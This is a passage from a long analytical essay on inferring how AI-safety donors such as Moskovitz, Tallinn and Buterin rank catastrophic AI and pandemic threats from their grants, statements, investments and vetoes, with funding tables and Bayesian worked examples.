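Loss of control comes first in three of the four rows. Pandemics overtake it if nearly two-thirds of the testing money went to tests for biological weapons and the rest to tests for deception. The analyst could check the split by reading the grant's description, if there is one, or by asking the testers. She should not choose a row because it is tidy. If the order holds under every reasonable way of classifying the grants, it probably reflects the grants themselves; otherwise, it mostly reflects how she classified them.

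Real grants are just as hard to classify. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against the people in charge, and most analysts would file that under loss of control. But its work on the Hugging Face hack concerned a harm that had already happened. A grant of that size is about a tenth of everything Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025, so moving it from one heading to another changes each heading's share by about ten percentage points.

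Adding up dollars is also misleading because some threats cost more to work on than others. A laboratory that develops vaccines needs buildings and equipment, while a group that drafts laws against the abuse of AI by governments needs a few lawyers. A donor who paid for every good project against both threats would seem to fear pandemics far more. Counting grants instead of dollars corrects for this a little, but then a $50,000 travel grant counts as much as Redwood's $36 million.

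Comparisons over time are safer, because the same donor's filing system and the same cost differences apply in both years. They work best with shares of giving, since a donor's total can rise merely because the donor has become richer. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have fortunes that depend heavily on AI. If so, they will have more to give to AI safety whenever AI companies do well, however worried they are. Tallinn agrees that the amount he gives tracks his wealth.

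### Several totals for much the same money

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the public talks about technology, has spent years mapping the organisations that warn of catastrophe from AI. Fortune (2025) reported that, by her count, Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of FTX, had together put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited her research to support his claim that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

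Her count is good evidence that these four men took the danger seriously, whatever one thinks of Sacks's use of it, but it is weak evidence of how any of them would rank the threats. It pools their donations, so it doesn't show how much each man gave. It leaves out what they gave to causes other than existential risk, so it can't show how high AI stood among their concerns. It also doesn't separate one threat from another.

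The value of the gifts is debatable too. In 2021 Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute tokens that the makers of a joke cryptocurrency had sent him unasked. He could not have sold them all at the quoted price, so the gift, though enormous on paper, cost him much less than a cheque for the same sum would have. Bankman-Fried's giving is even harder to value, because the Future Fund's staff warned when they resigned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. An analyst has to decide whether to count unpaid promises in the total.

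Others have counted much more. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, described a network of donors centred on Coefficient Giving that had spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged $37.8 billion more. The New York Post reported this as the cost of "AI doomerism". The blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls that report "deceptive even for them".

| Who counted | What the figure covers | Total |
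|---|---|---|
| Weiss-Blatt | Four donors' money for existential risk from AI | More than $1 billion |
| Bull Moose Project | Money the network has already spent | $5.9 billion |
| Bull Moose Project | The network's gifts to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations | More than $611 million |
| Bull Moose Project | Money the network has publicly pledged | $37.8 billion |

The $5.9 billion figure cannot measure anyone's fear of AI. Coefficient Giving has given away about $7 billion in its history, including large sums for global health and farm animals, so the $5.9 billion must include a lot of money unrelated to AI. The $611 million figure looks too small. Coefficient's AI safety commitments for 2024 and 2025 alone total $519 million, which leaves little room for its earlier grants, other donors' gifts and all political donations. Commitments are not the same as payments, which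 may explain part of the difference.

Such disagreements existed even when the sums were tiny. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* collects some older estimates, including about $9 million for the whole field in 2017 and between $10 million and $50 million for 2020. The overview sensibly starts from earlier estimates and corrects them with grant data, but the fivefold range for 2020 shows how loosely people had defined the field.

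Pledges should never go in the same total as past grants. A past grant is money the donor has already given, and it has a recipient, so an analyst can assign it to a threat. A pledge may shrink with the share price, and it can't be assigned to a threat because it has no recipient yet. Chen asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose 80% of their value within two years. After such a fall, the Anthropic founders' $112 billion pledge would be worth about $22 billion, even if they kept it in full.

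Projections are weaker evidence still. Berger expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but Stan notes that the figure comes from a model and that no one has committed to giving it. No one knows which causes the money would fund, either. Pollard reports that charities from global health to animal welfare are hoping for some of it, and that the philosopher Peter Singer sees it as a rare chance to reduce extreme poverty. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, remembers a car ride with Amodei when both were doctoral students, during which they discussed which charitable causes could do the most good. That is mild evidence that the founders' interest in giving is older than their money, but it is not evidence that they will put AI safety first.

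### Stakes in AI companies

Advocates of judging donors by their money should also want to count investments, because donors invest more than they donate, though the hope of profit makes investments harder to interpret.

Moskovitz and Tuna were among the first to invest in Anthropic, and Moskovitz was for a time a non-voting observer on its board. The investment would make sense if he was worried about AI, but also if he thought Anthropic would make money. He told the Times that they wanted to promote safety, which fits his history with OpenAI. He had donated to it in its early days and fell out with its leaders as it became more of a business, and Anthropic was a rival that promised to be careful.

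In early 2025 they transferred the stake to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the recipient, according to Jacobine's copy of the Times article. Few people who had invested purely for profit would have made the transfer, but it cost them less than today's prices suggest. Bass (2026), a critic of the couple, puts the stake at $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion some sixteen months later, and what they knowingly gave up was closer to the smaller sum. They had also signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away most of their fortune, in 2010. If they meant it, they were transferring money they already planned to give to charity.

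Bass reads the transfer differently. He says that the shares went to Good Ventures, which the couple's spokesman has not confirmed, and that safety groups funded from them depend financially on Anthropic not failing. If he is right about the recipient, that is a fair worry about the groups' independence. But it would not show what Moskovitz and Tuna fear, because they would have had reason to give the shares away whether they feared loss of control or pandemics.

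Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, and had earlier invested in DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. His usual defence is that his money displaces that of less careful investors. He has since also argued that the faster AI progresses, the more dangerous the world will be, the more his philanthropy will be needed, and the more his AI shares will be worth. So a donor who is worried about AI might buy AI shares as a hedge.

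He admits this has two weaknesses. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so if AI moves very fast he may not get the money out in time to spend it. Investing may also look like approval, which made him hesitate when he was deciding about Anthropic; he discussed it with Yudkowsky around that time.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* objects that Tallinn is also the main funder of SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies on their safety, and compares this to an early investor in a drug company paying for the institute that evaluates the drug. The same article concedes that SaferAI has downgraded companies three times, so the ratings are not simply friendly. Tallinn could have made both his investment in Anthropic and his grant to SaferAI because he wanted influence over the industry or because he feared it. His warnings long before Anthropic existed help distinguish these motives, but that evidence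 comes from his statements, not his money.

Musk seems the simplest case, since he signed the pause letter and founded xAI in the same year. On a crude reading, the billions he spent on xAI show what he really thinks, and he signed the letter for show because it cost him nothing.

The prisoner's dilemma fits Musk's situation well. Suppose a company owner would most like to race alone while everyone else pauses, followed by everyone pausing, then everyone racing, and last of all pausing while the others race. If no pause comes, this owner will start a company and still honestly prefer that everybody had stopped, so signing a pause letter is consistent with founding a company. An owner who thinks AI is harmless would start the company too, so founding xAI does little to show whether Musk is frightened. Investing in a race is evidence about what someone expects other people to do, and revealed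 preference works only when the analyst knows which options were open.

### Political gifts

US campaign finance filings are another public, dated record, though they omit money that passes through some non-profit groups. Political gifts to influence AI policy have grown quickly. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise unlimited sums), launched in 2025 to oppose AI regulation, with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. By October 2026 it was reporting no new donations for the quarter, while groups that favour regulation had become a major force in campaign funding, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

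Amodei gave $1 million to one of those groups, Public First, in July, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. He may have given it because he is worried and wants rules, or because rules would burden smaller rivals more than Anthropic. Either way, the gift supports regulation, which someone could want as a remedy for any of the four threats.

Amodei's gift wasn't costly for him either. The founders' pledge implies that the seven hold about $140 billion of shares, or $20 billion each if split equally. The equivalent gift for a person with $200,000 would be $10, about what people were offering for juicers.

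Moskovitz's political giving is much larger, and he is one of the biggest donors to the Democratic Party. He may give partly because he fears authoritarian government, and a Democrat who feared that most might well see AI as the tool that would make it permanent. Or he may just agree with the party about taxes and health care. Coefficient Giving holds back on American democracy because it is a less neglected cause, so someone who read only its grants would place the defence of democracy low on Moskovitz's list, even though his campaign donations alone would put it near the top.

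## The case that grants do not show the donor's own ranking

Moskovitz's campaign donations and Coefficient Giving's grants give the defence of democracy very different weight, partly because different people choose them. Moskovitz can write a cheque to a candidate himself, but staff find and recommend the grants. For this reason, people who distrust grant records doubt that a list of grants shows what the donor thinks, though they agree that money is harder to part with than words.

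### Who chooses the grants

Moskovitz told Stratechery that he used to get drawn into conversations in which he disagreed with Open Philanthropy's programme officers, the staff who recommend grants. He was running Asana at the time and "wouldn't have time to really pursue my version of the argument". He said this was partly why he stepped down. So outsiders probably credit him with some grants that he had doubts about. He did not name those grants or confirm that the arguments were about AI, so outsiders cannot exclude them when inferring his ranking.

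He had been blunter in June 2024, in an online exchange with people in the effective altruism movement. He wrote that he couldn't know all the grantees and didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either. One of his examples was a 2019 grant from his philanthropy to a group that went on to support Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, but many locals concluded that Moskovitz backed Boudin, though he says he did not even vote for him.

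How closely donors supervise their staff also changes over time. According to Berger, Open Philanthropy's staff at first got grants approved by emailing Tuna, and later made many decisions on their own. In early 2024 he wrote that Tuna had become more involved again, and that some of those decisions would now reflect her views and those of her husband, Dustin Moskovitz. A grant from 2021 is therefore weaker evidence of what either of them thinks than a grant from 2025. Moskovitz has also had more time for the work since he stepped down as Asana's CEO.

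Tallinn delegates more formally, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes much of the detail. In its 2025 round, twelve outside assessors, whom the fund calls recommenders, decided how to spend his money. Six served on a Main Track, three on a Freedom Track and three on a Fairness Track.

After talking to one another, the recommenders revised their estimates of what each applicant would do with more money. Tallinn likewise estimated how much good would come of letting each recommender allocate more. Software combined the two sets of estimates by simulating many ways of dividing the decisions. Tallinn could then adjust the amounts.

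In a simplified version with invented figures, Tallinn has $3 million and two recommenders, Anna and Boris. He rates the first million that Anna allocates at 10, her second at 6 and her third at 3. He rates Boris's first million at 8 and his second at 4. The three highest ratings are 10, 8 and 6, so Anna allocates $2 million and Boris $1 million. Anna spends her first million on research into deceptive AI and her second on detecting new viruses. Boris gives his to lawyers who fight government abuse of AI. Tallinn compared only the recommenders, but because each threat gets $1 million, someone reading the list of grants might conclude that he fears all three equally.

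The real round shows how far the results can drift from anybody's plan.

| Who recommended the money | Number of people | What the fund expected | What they recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.80 million |
| Simulated average of all twelve | None | No estimate | $3.58 million |

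The Freedom Track's $13.99 million is weak evidence that Tallinn has become very worried about tyranny, because recommenders could support applicants from any track. The fund says they did so often enough to make the tracks less meaningful. The Freedom Track's largest recommendation was $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. The Main Track recommended only $46,000 for the institute, perhaps because two of the track's six members, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run the institute and recused themselves.

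Classifying the money by the track each applicant requested does not help much. Applicants that asked to be considered only for the Freedom Track received $1.11 million, and those that asked for both special tracks received $10.71 million. The share of the round that went to "freedom" was therefore 3%, 34% or 41%, depending on whether an outsider counts the first group, both groups or everything the Freedom Track recommended.

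Some sums did not reflect any one person's opinion. Of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, a safety research group, $676,000 came from the simulated average. Other sums depended on the applicants' choices. Many applicants accepted part of their money as a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other people donate too, and the software gave them a boost because the pledge would bring in outside money. Tallinn described the pledges as an experiment to help applicants raise funds more widely, because the fund's money was "getting ridiculously contested". The pledges made up $9.71 million, or 28%, of the round. Two groups that every recommender admired equally could therefore receive different amounts because only one had chosen matching.

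The fund had also paid some applicants before the recommenders finished. By then the Center for AI Safety had received $433,911, about $145,000 more than the recommenders eventually thought it should have.

### Neglect and opportunity

Even a donor who picks every grant personally might not fund threats in the order he fears them. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving considers how neglected a cause is as well as how much is at stake.

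He also thinks philanthropy should pay for work that has a strong ethical case but would not win a majority of votes or attract paying customers. He gave this as part of the reason Coefficient funds global health, and it would also justify its large grants for farm animals. On AI, he said that Redwood Research would clearly not exist without philanthropists and that the government institutes that test AI models have struggled to keep their staff.

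By that logic, if governments started funding such testing generously, Coefficient would have a good reason to leave it to them, no matter how dangerous Berger thought AI was.

Grants also depend on which groups are available to fund. Suppose a donor would spend $50 million to prevent a seizure of power but can find only $10 million worth of competent groups working on it. The other $40 million will go elsewhere, perhaps to a threat that worries the donor less. Such a shortage is realistic, because the leaders who met at a February 2026 summit on existential risk broadly agreed that AI safety is now shorter of talented people than of money.

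Tallinn has said that opportunity shapes his giving. In 2025 a reader asked him why he, a European, spent so much of his money in the United States. He answered that it was because of the available options, and partly because his early choices had constrained later ones. When he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew about it lived around San Francisco, apart from a few people in Oxford, so he found his collaborators there. Someone who looked only at his grants might have concluded that he thinks the danger will come from American laboratories, or that he has given up on European governments.

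Path dependence may affect which threats he funds as well as which places. Yudkowsky, who worries about loss of control, persuaded him in 2009. If he had met a persuasive virologist first, he might now know more people who work on pandemics and fund more of them. He gave Perry reasons for his ranking that do not depend on whom he knows, so path dependence would not make the ranking insincere. But his grants would probably lean towards loss of control even if he came to think the two threats equally bad.

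Another reader asked whether he had a plan for his remaining money, given how soon he expects powerful AI. He had none, and wrote that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, "it's not obvious at all what to spend it on". A donor can be sure which danger is greatest without knowing what to spend money on to prevent it.

### What AI safety leaders fear and what they would fund

A survey for that February 2026 summit gives some idea of how often people's spending does not match their fears. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a non-profit that runs events for the movement, invited leaders and prominent thinkers in the field, and 59 of them let the organisers publish their answers.

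This survey's median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. The mean was 34%, and individual answers ran from 5% to 95%. The organisers also asked whether people who work on existential risk should direct more or less of their resources, "on the current margin", to each of several problems. Respondents answered on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

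| Problem | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People using AI to take over, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state | +0.78 |
| Making the long-term future better, beyond avoiding disaster | +0.51 |
| Misaligned AI taking over | −0.14 |

The group saw a substantial chance of catastrophe but leaned slightly against putting more into work on loss of control, the threat that most people associate with the field. 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more put into work on seizure of power. Only 15% of respondents included technical AI safety research among the three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy ranked near the top.

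The average of −0.14 is weak evidence by itself. If answers typically varied by about one point from person to person, the average of 59 answers could easily be off by 0.13 by chance, so the true average might be zero. The −0.14 also combines two groups that disagreed. Respondents who put even odds on AGI by 2032 or earlier leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less. Moskovitz has short timelines, so an outsider guessing his view from this survey should use the first group.

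A negative number also does not mean that respondents thought misaligned AI unimportant, because they were asked about a change from the current level. Someone who believed the field spends 60% of its effort on misaligned AI and should spend 55% would have answered "less", while still wanting it to receive more than everything else combined.

The comments are better evidence, because some respondents explained how they had answered. One thought that all the problems were extremely important and deserved much more support, so had focused on which seemed most neglected. Another wanted less spent on terrorists who use AI to make pathogens, because national security agencies were likely to deal with that threat in the near term. This respondent also thought those agencies were more likely to cause an authoritarian takeover than to prevent one, and wanted relatively more spent on preventing it.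 Neither answer depended on which threat was most probable. A donor who reasoned like the second respondent would give little to biosecurity but could still believe that a pandemic was coming.

The 25% covers all causes combined, so the survey does not prove that respondents considered misaligned AI the most likely disaster. Respondents also defined disempowerment differently. One would not have counted a future in which AI systems ran everything but human preferences still had a major influence.

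Critics also objected to the sample. One commenter argued that the organisers had invited people who already shared a cluster of ideas, and had given them a reading list with several essays by prominent members of that cluster promoting AI-enabled takeover as a priority. The survey then reported that leaders agreed. The commenter guessed that the invitees represent about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another critic thought that pause campaigners, academic researchers and others were missing or under-represented.

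An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon replaced the original selection of essays, and that many people had probably answered before reading any, though he did not have full data. He had run the survey partly because he had already heard people disagree about how the field was spending its resources, so some respondents must have formed their views earlier.

The first critic also thought the question was ambiguous. Some respondents may have assumed that the field's total resources would grow, and so asked for more for every problem. Others may have assumed a fixed total, so that giving more to one problem meant taking it from another. If misaligned AI already received the most, it would be an obvious problem to take resources from.

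These objections seriously weaken any claim about what AI safety leaders in general want. They weaken the narrower point that matters for interpreting grants less, because even a biased sample can show that informed people often consider who else is paying when they are asked where the next dollar should go. However, none of the 59 answers can be attributed to a particular donor, and the survey doesn't show how many donors reason this way.

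### Buterin's half-billion-dollar gift

Buterin's 2021 gift to the Future of Life Institute is the clearest case of a large donation that shows almost nothing about the donor's ranking. He gave Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose anonymous founder had sent him half of all the coins in 2020, hoping his name would attract buyers. The founder warned in a mock technical paper that the coin would survive only as long as Buterin did not sell, according to Fortune (2021).

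By the following spring the coins were worth more than $1 billion on paper, and Buterin wanted to get rid of them before the bubble burst. Malwa (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI*, reports that to access them he phoned his stepmother in Canada and asked her to read out a 78-digit number from a paper in his closet. He sold what he could and gave $50 million to GiveWell, which recommends charities. He divided the rest between CryptoRelief, a fund for medical relief in India, and the institute.

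Buterin expected the institute to get between $10 million and $25 million for its coins, because so few people were trading them. It got about $500 million. An analyst who credits him with giving $500 million is therefore recording 20 to 50 times what he thought he was giving. He named his expected range almost five years later, when he had reasons to distance himself from the gift, so he may be misremembering in his own favor. But Fortune reported that the coin's price fell by a third after his donations, which supports his account.

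Buterin did not think he was giving the money mainly for AI, either. In a post on X on 13 March 2026, he recalled that the institute had shown him a plan covering all the major existential risks, including biological and nuclear ones, as well as promoting peace and helping people find out what is true. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires* reproduces long passages of the post. He wrote that the institute had since turned to political and cultural campaigning on AI, and had explained that AGI was coming quickly and somebody had to counter the lobbying budgets of large AI companies.

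Buterin worried that such well-funded political campaigns could "solve problems in a way that is both authoritarian and fragile". On biosecurity, for example, he wrote that the institute's main approach was to make AI models and the machines that build biological material refuse dangerous requests. He thought people would find ways around these restrictions, and that supporters of the approach might then want to ban open-source AI and later help one trusted company dominate the world. He also pointed out that governments usually exempt their national security agencies from such rules, although those agencies are often a source of the danger. Malwa reports that Buterin had raised his concerns with the institute several times before going public.

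The post is much better evidence of what Buterin fears than the gift is. It shows that in 2026 he was still worried enough about centralised control to criticise an organisation he had made rich, but not that he had stopped fearing AI itself. He praised the institute's research on how to keep AI from concentrating power, and its Pro-Human AI Declaration for uniting people of different politics and countries.

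His more recent spending is also better evidence than the gift, although it is far smaller. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports that he has put about $40 million into research on secure hardware and systems. He chose the purpose and the amount, and the work matches the defensive technologies he recommends in his essays. But secure computers would protect people from both a rogue AI and government spying, so even this spending does not show which he fears more.

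### Whether a veto reveals more than a grant

Defenders of grant records can answer much of this by pointing out that donors choose who allocates their money and can overrule those people, so a grant that goes through has at least the donor's consent. On this view, delegation makes grants a less reliable guide to the donor's ranking, but not a worthless one.

Tallinn's 2025 round offers some support for this case. The three Freedom Track recommenders directed an average of $4.7 million each, the six on the Main Track $2.5 million each, and the three on the Fairness Track $0.6 million each. Tallinn's ratings of the recommenders helped to determine those sums, so of the published figures they probably come closest to showing his own opinion. He seems to have preferred to let the Freedom Track recommenders spend his money, but that may be because he shares their fears or because he thinks they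 are good judges of people and projects. One of the three was Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who doubted that the superintelligence statement would have much effect. A donor could value his scepticism without sharing his ranking.

A donor also has to look at a grant to consent to it. Another participant in the 2024 exchange suggested that Moskovitz could evaluate a group's work himself if he had the time, and Moskovitz replied that time was the problem. For a donor as busy as he was then, most grants went through because he did not object, and he often did not object because he had not examined them.

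A veto is different, because the donor has to act. In the best-documented example, Berger (2024) told the effective altruism movement on 14 June 2024, in *An update from Good Ventures*, that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation was withdrawing from a handful of areas. They included the welfare of wild animals, insects and farmed shrimp, and research on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Good Ventures said these areas made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one programme. It also said that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff.

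A donor's veto can be much stronger evidence of their ranking than a grant they let through. Suppose staff recommend a grant against some threat and, to use invented figures, a donor who ranks the threat high would block 1% of such grants, while a donor who ranks it low would block 10%. If we start with a 50% probability that the donor ranks the threat high, a grant that goes through raises it only to 52%, because the likelihood ratio is 99 to 90. A veto lowers it to 9%, because the ratio is 1 to 10.

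But donors block grants for reasons unrelated to how they rank threats. If both kinds of donor would block a further 9% of grants because they had no time to defend them, their veto rates become 10% and 19%. A veto then lowers the probability only to 34%.

The second version fits Good Ventures better. It said that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that its leaders were stretched too thin and wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt more committed to. A foundation may say such things out of politeness to grantees it stops funding, but Moskovitz gave similar reasons at length and less politely. He wrote that energy, attention and political influence were scarcer for him than money, and that he felt responsible for whatever his grantees did with his funds. He was annoyed when readers reduced these reasons to a fear of bad publicity.

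A donor's veto can make grants a misleading guide to his view of AI risk. Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, and its head, Oliver Habryka, complained that Open Philanthropy could no longer fund it even though it works on AI safety. Moskovitz objected to the norms of the community around it, which he thought made room for people with offensive opinions. He wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for that community "even if it seems to have positive EV", meaning even if he expected the money to do good on balance. In Tallinn's 2025 round, the recommenders gave Lightcone $1.3 million. This difference between the two donors' grants comes from Moskovitz's opinion of the community, so it doesn't show that they disagree about AI risk.

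The withdrawals also show little about how Moskovitz and Tuna rank the main AI threats, because most of the areas concerned animals or the moral standing of AI. Moskovitz did say that AI safety deserved more of his limited attention then, which is useful, but relying on it means taking a donor at his word again. Berger later said that Good Ventures was again open to funding research on the moral standing of AI, and to considering a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, so the earlier refusals were not permanent.

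Most vetoes never become public. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's table gives the amounts after Tallinn's final adjustments, so readers can't see what he changed. Staff may also stop proposing grants they expect a donor to refuse. Habryka warned Moskovitz that this was happening after the 2024 withdrawal, and Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had had an unintended chilling effect. Where staff have held back, a gap in the grants reflects their guess about the donor's opinion, and the donor may not know they made that guess.

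## Where the views part, and how to weigh the evidence together

If Coefficient Giving's staff stop proposing grants they expect Moskovitz to refuse, the resulting gap in its grants is poor evidence of what he fears but good evidence of what Coefficient will fund next year. That may be all a charity needs to know when deciding where to apply. People who argue about whether to trust donors' words or their money are often trying to infer different rankings, or the rankings of different people. They also disagree about how much it matters when a donor benefits from making a statement, and about how quickly evidence goes out of date.

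### What divides the views

An outsider who wants to know which threat a donor considers most likely, or most harmful, should look first for an interview or essay that gives reasons, because only a donor's words can separate probability from severity. A stated probability for each threat would be better still, but donors rarely give one. Grants are the best evidence of where the people who chose them thought the next dollar would do the most good, because those people were comparing ways to spend money. Signatures on open letters show that a donor takes AI seriously but are little help in working out how the donor ranks the risks.

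The more a donor delegates, the less the grants show about the donor's own ranking. An outsider then has to rely on what the donor says in person, and even that can be ambiguous. Moskovitz told Stratechery that "We certainly were involved in the chip exports", meaning American limits on selling advanced AI chips abroad. He chaired Open Philanthropy at the time, so "we" might mean him and Tuna, the staff, or all of them. He then gave his own reason, that he expects powerful AI soon and so thinks the limits will matter, but the policy may still have been someone else's idea.

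Two remarks about Anthropic from 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading, show how much it matters whether a donor gains by speaking. Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit has been built into Anthropic's DNA", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The company was raising $81.3 billion from the share sale and another $26 billion privately. Any chief executive selling his company as the careful one would have said much the same, whatever he feared, so the remark has a likelihood ratio of about 1. That day The New York Times published Moskovitz's demand that Anthropic stop racing. He and Tuna had already given their shares to a nonprofit, so he was not risking his own money, but a lower share price would leave the nonprofit with less to spend. His remark is better evidence of worry than Amodei's, although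 neither shows which threat worries the speaker most.

People who prefer grants as evidence have a strong argument here, since most donations bring the donor no profit, but a grant can still buy influence or goodwill. The best evidence on this point is a statement or gift that goes against the donor's interests.

Some evidence goes out of date faster than the rest. Buterin lowered his estimate of catastrophe to 8–9% in 2024, mainly because AI seemed to be improving more slowly. By 28 November 2026, Buterin (2026) was writing in *Contra Scott on SURA* that AI had gone from chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis in two years. His reason for the lower figure no longer holds, so 8–9% is not a reliable figure to quote as his current view. We know this only because he gave the reason along with the number. A recent, dated statement that includes a reason is therefore the best source for what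 a donor thinks now. Grants lag behind, because staff may be carrying out a strategy they wrote a year or two earlier, but yearly totals are good for spotting a slow change that the donor never mentions.

### Combining three weak pieces of evidence

An analyst wants to know whether a donor ranks loss of control above engineered pandemics by expected harm. He signed the extinction statement and stressed biological risk in an interview, but his grants lean towards loss of control. She starts from even odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence. All the ratios are invented.

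| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability that he ranks loss of control higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Signature on the extinction statement | 1.33 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |
| Interview stressing biological risk | 0.5 | 0.67 to 1 | 40% |
| Grants leaning towards loss of control | 1.5 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| He answers "loss of control" when asked to rank the two | 10 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

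The interview's ratio is below 1 because the interview suggests that the donor fears pandemics more. The grants' ratio is only 1.5 because staff may have chosen the grants, and because a donor who feared pandemics more might still leave pandemic work to governments.

After the first three pieces of evidence, the analyst is back at even odds. If she had just counted them, she would have found two for loss of control and one for pandemics, and wrongly concluded that the donor probably ranks loss of control higher.

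She can't know the ratios precisely, so she should try others. If he spoke about viruses for an hour without prompting, the interview's ratio might be 0.3, and the first three pieces of evidence would leave the probability at 38%. If the interviewer ran a biology podcast, the ratio might be 0.8, and they would leave it at 62%. The uncertainty matters much less once she includes the direct answer, which raises the probability to 86% in the first case and 94% in the second.

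The ratios also depend on which ranking she is inferring. Suppose she asks instead which threat he thinks the next grant would do more to reduce. The signature is then almost irrelevant, the interview matters less and the grants matter more, so she might use ratios of 1.1, 0.7 and 3. The same evidence now gives a probability of about 70%. Two analysts could therefore both be right if one called the evidence balanced and the other said it favoured loss of control.

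Even a direct answer gets a likelihood ratio of only 10, because a donor who ranks pandemics higher might still say "loss of control" if he misunderstood the question, was thinking of his next grant, or wanted to encourage the people in the room.

### Why five interviews do not count as five

A donor's later interviews are rarely independent of the first. Tallinn's were not, and interviewers often ask about whatever they read in an earlier one. If the donor had given five interviews stressing biological risk, multiplying the odds by 0.5 for each would lower the probability that he ranks loss of control higher from 50% to 3%, which is probably too far.

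Suppose the donor, having stressed biology once, would do so again in 90% of later interviews if he ranks loss of control higher, and in 95% if he ranks pandemics higher. The first interview lowers to 33% the probability that he ranks loss of control higher. Each of the other four has a likelihood ratio of 90 to 95, so together they lower it only to 29%.

A later interview that repeats a donor's earlier ranking counts for more if the donor had a reason to say something different. The audience might have been hostile, the interviewer might have offered a different list of threats, or the donor might have bought or sold a large stake in an AI company since the earlier statement.

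Different kinds of evidence can also overlap. Tallinn sat on the board of the Center for AI Safety, signed its extinction statement, and funded grants to it. Using a separate ratio for each would count one relationship three times. Press coverage overlaps completely with the statements it reports. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) summarised Buterin's November essay a week after it came out. The summary helps readers follow his argument but is not further evidence of what he believes.

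Donors can also agree because their views have a common origin. Buterin and Tallinn both rank AI above nuclear war because a nuclear war would leave survivors. Buterin made this argument in *My techno-optimism* (2023), where he thanks Tallinn, among others, for feedback. Both men may hold the view sincerely, but their agreement is weak evidence that a third donor will share it.

### Checking old evidence against later conduct

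Outsiders can test a source by asking whether it would have helped them predict what the donor did next, which doesn't require guessing what the donor thinks. The table applies this test to four pieces of evidence about Buterin and Moskovitz.

| Earlier evidence | A natural prediction for 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Buterin's 2021 gift to the Future of Life Institute | He would support its work on AI | He criticised its campaigns in public |
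| Buterin's 2023 essay | He would oppose giving one group control of advanced AI, and pay for defensive technology | He did both |
| Moskovitz's absence from the 2023 pause letter | He would oppose calls to slow AI down | He told every frontier company to slow down |
| Moskovitz's signature on the 2023 extinction statement | He would still worry about AI | He did |

Buterin's essay does best. In 2023 he objected to making AI safe by putting a trusted group in charge, and in November 2026 he raised the same objection to a new proposal, which the writer Scott Alexander called plan C. Under plan C, the more careful companies would build very powerful AI as fast as they could, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. Alexander preferred this to SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the idea that employees who think their AI company is reckless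 should resign at once and warn the press and governments. Buterin wrote that plan C amounts to the same thing as openly nationalistic calls to win the race, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys speed up. According to EconoTimes, he also argued that if several companies followed plan C, each could see the others as a threat, and an arms race would follow.

He had explained part of his worry on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024. If AI progress came in sudden leaps, he said, whoever made the first one could find all the other improvements before anyone else "and then they take over everything". So the 2026 essay fits what he had been saying for three years. Writing it was also hard for him, because he had counted Alexander among his top five heroes since he was a teenager.

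Agreement between his essays shows only that he is consistent in print. His $40 million for secure hardware and systems is better confirmation, because it funded the kind of work he had recommended in the 2023 essay. It is still unclear which of his two fears is greater, because he does not choose between them in the 2026 essay. That essay describes people who expect AI to be a new industrial revolution and people who think it may be powerful enough to destroy the world within three years, and explains why each group might object to what the leading companies are doing.

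The gift is weak evidence because the obvious prediction from it was false. A better prediction would have required Buterin's explanation of what he had expected, which he did not give until 2026.

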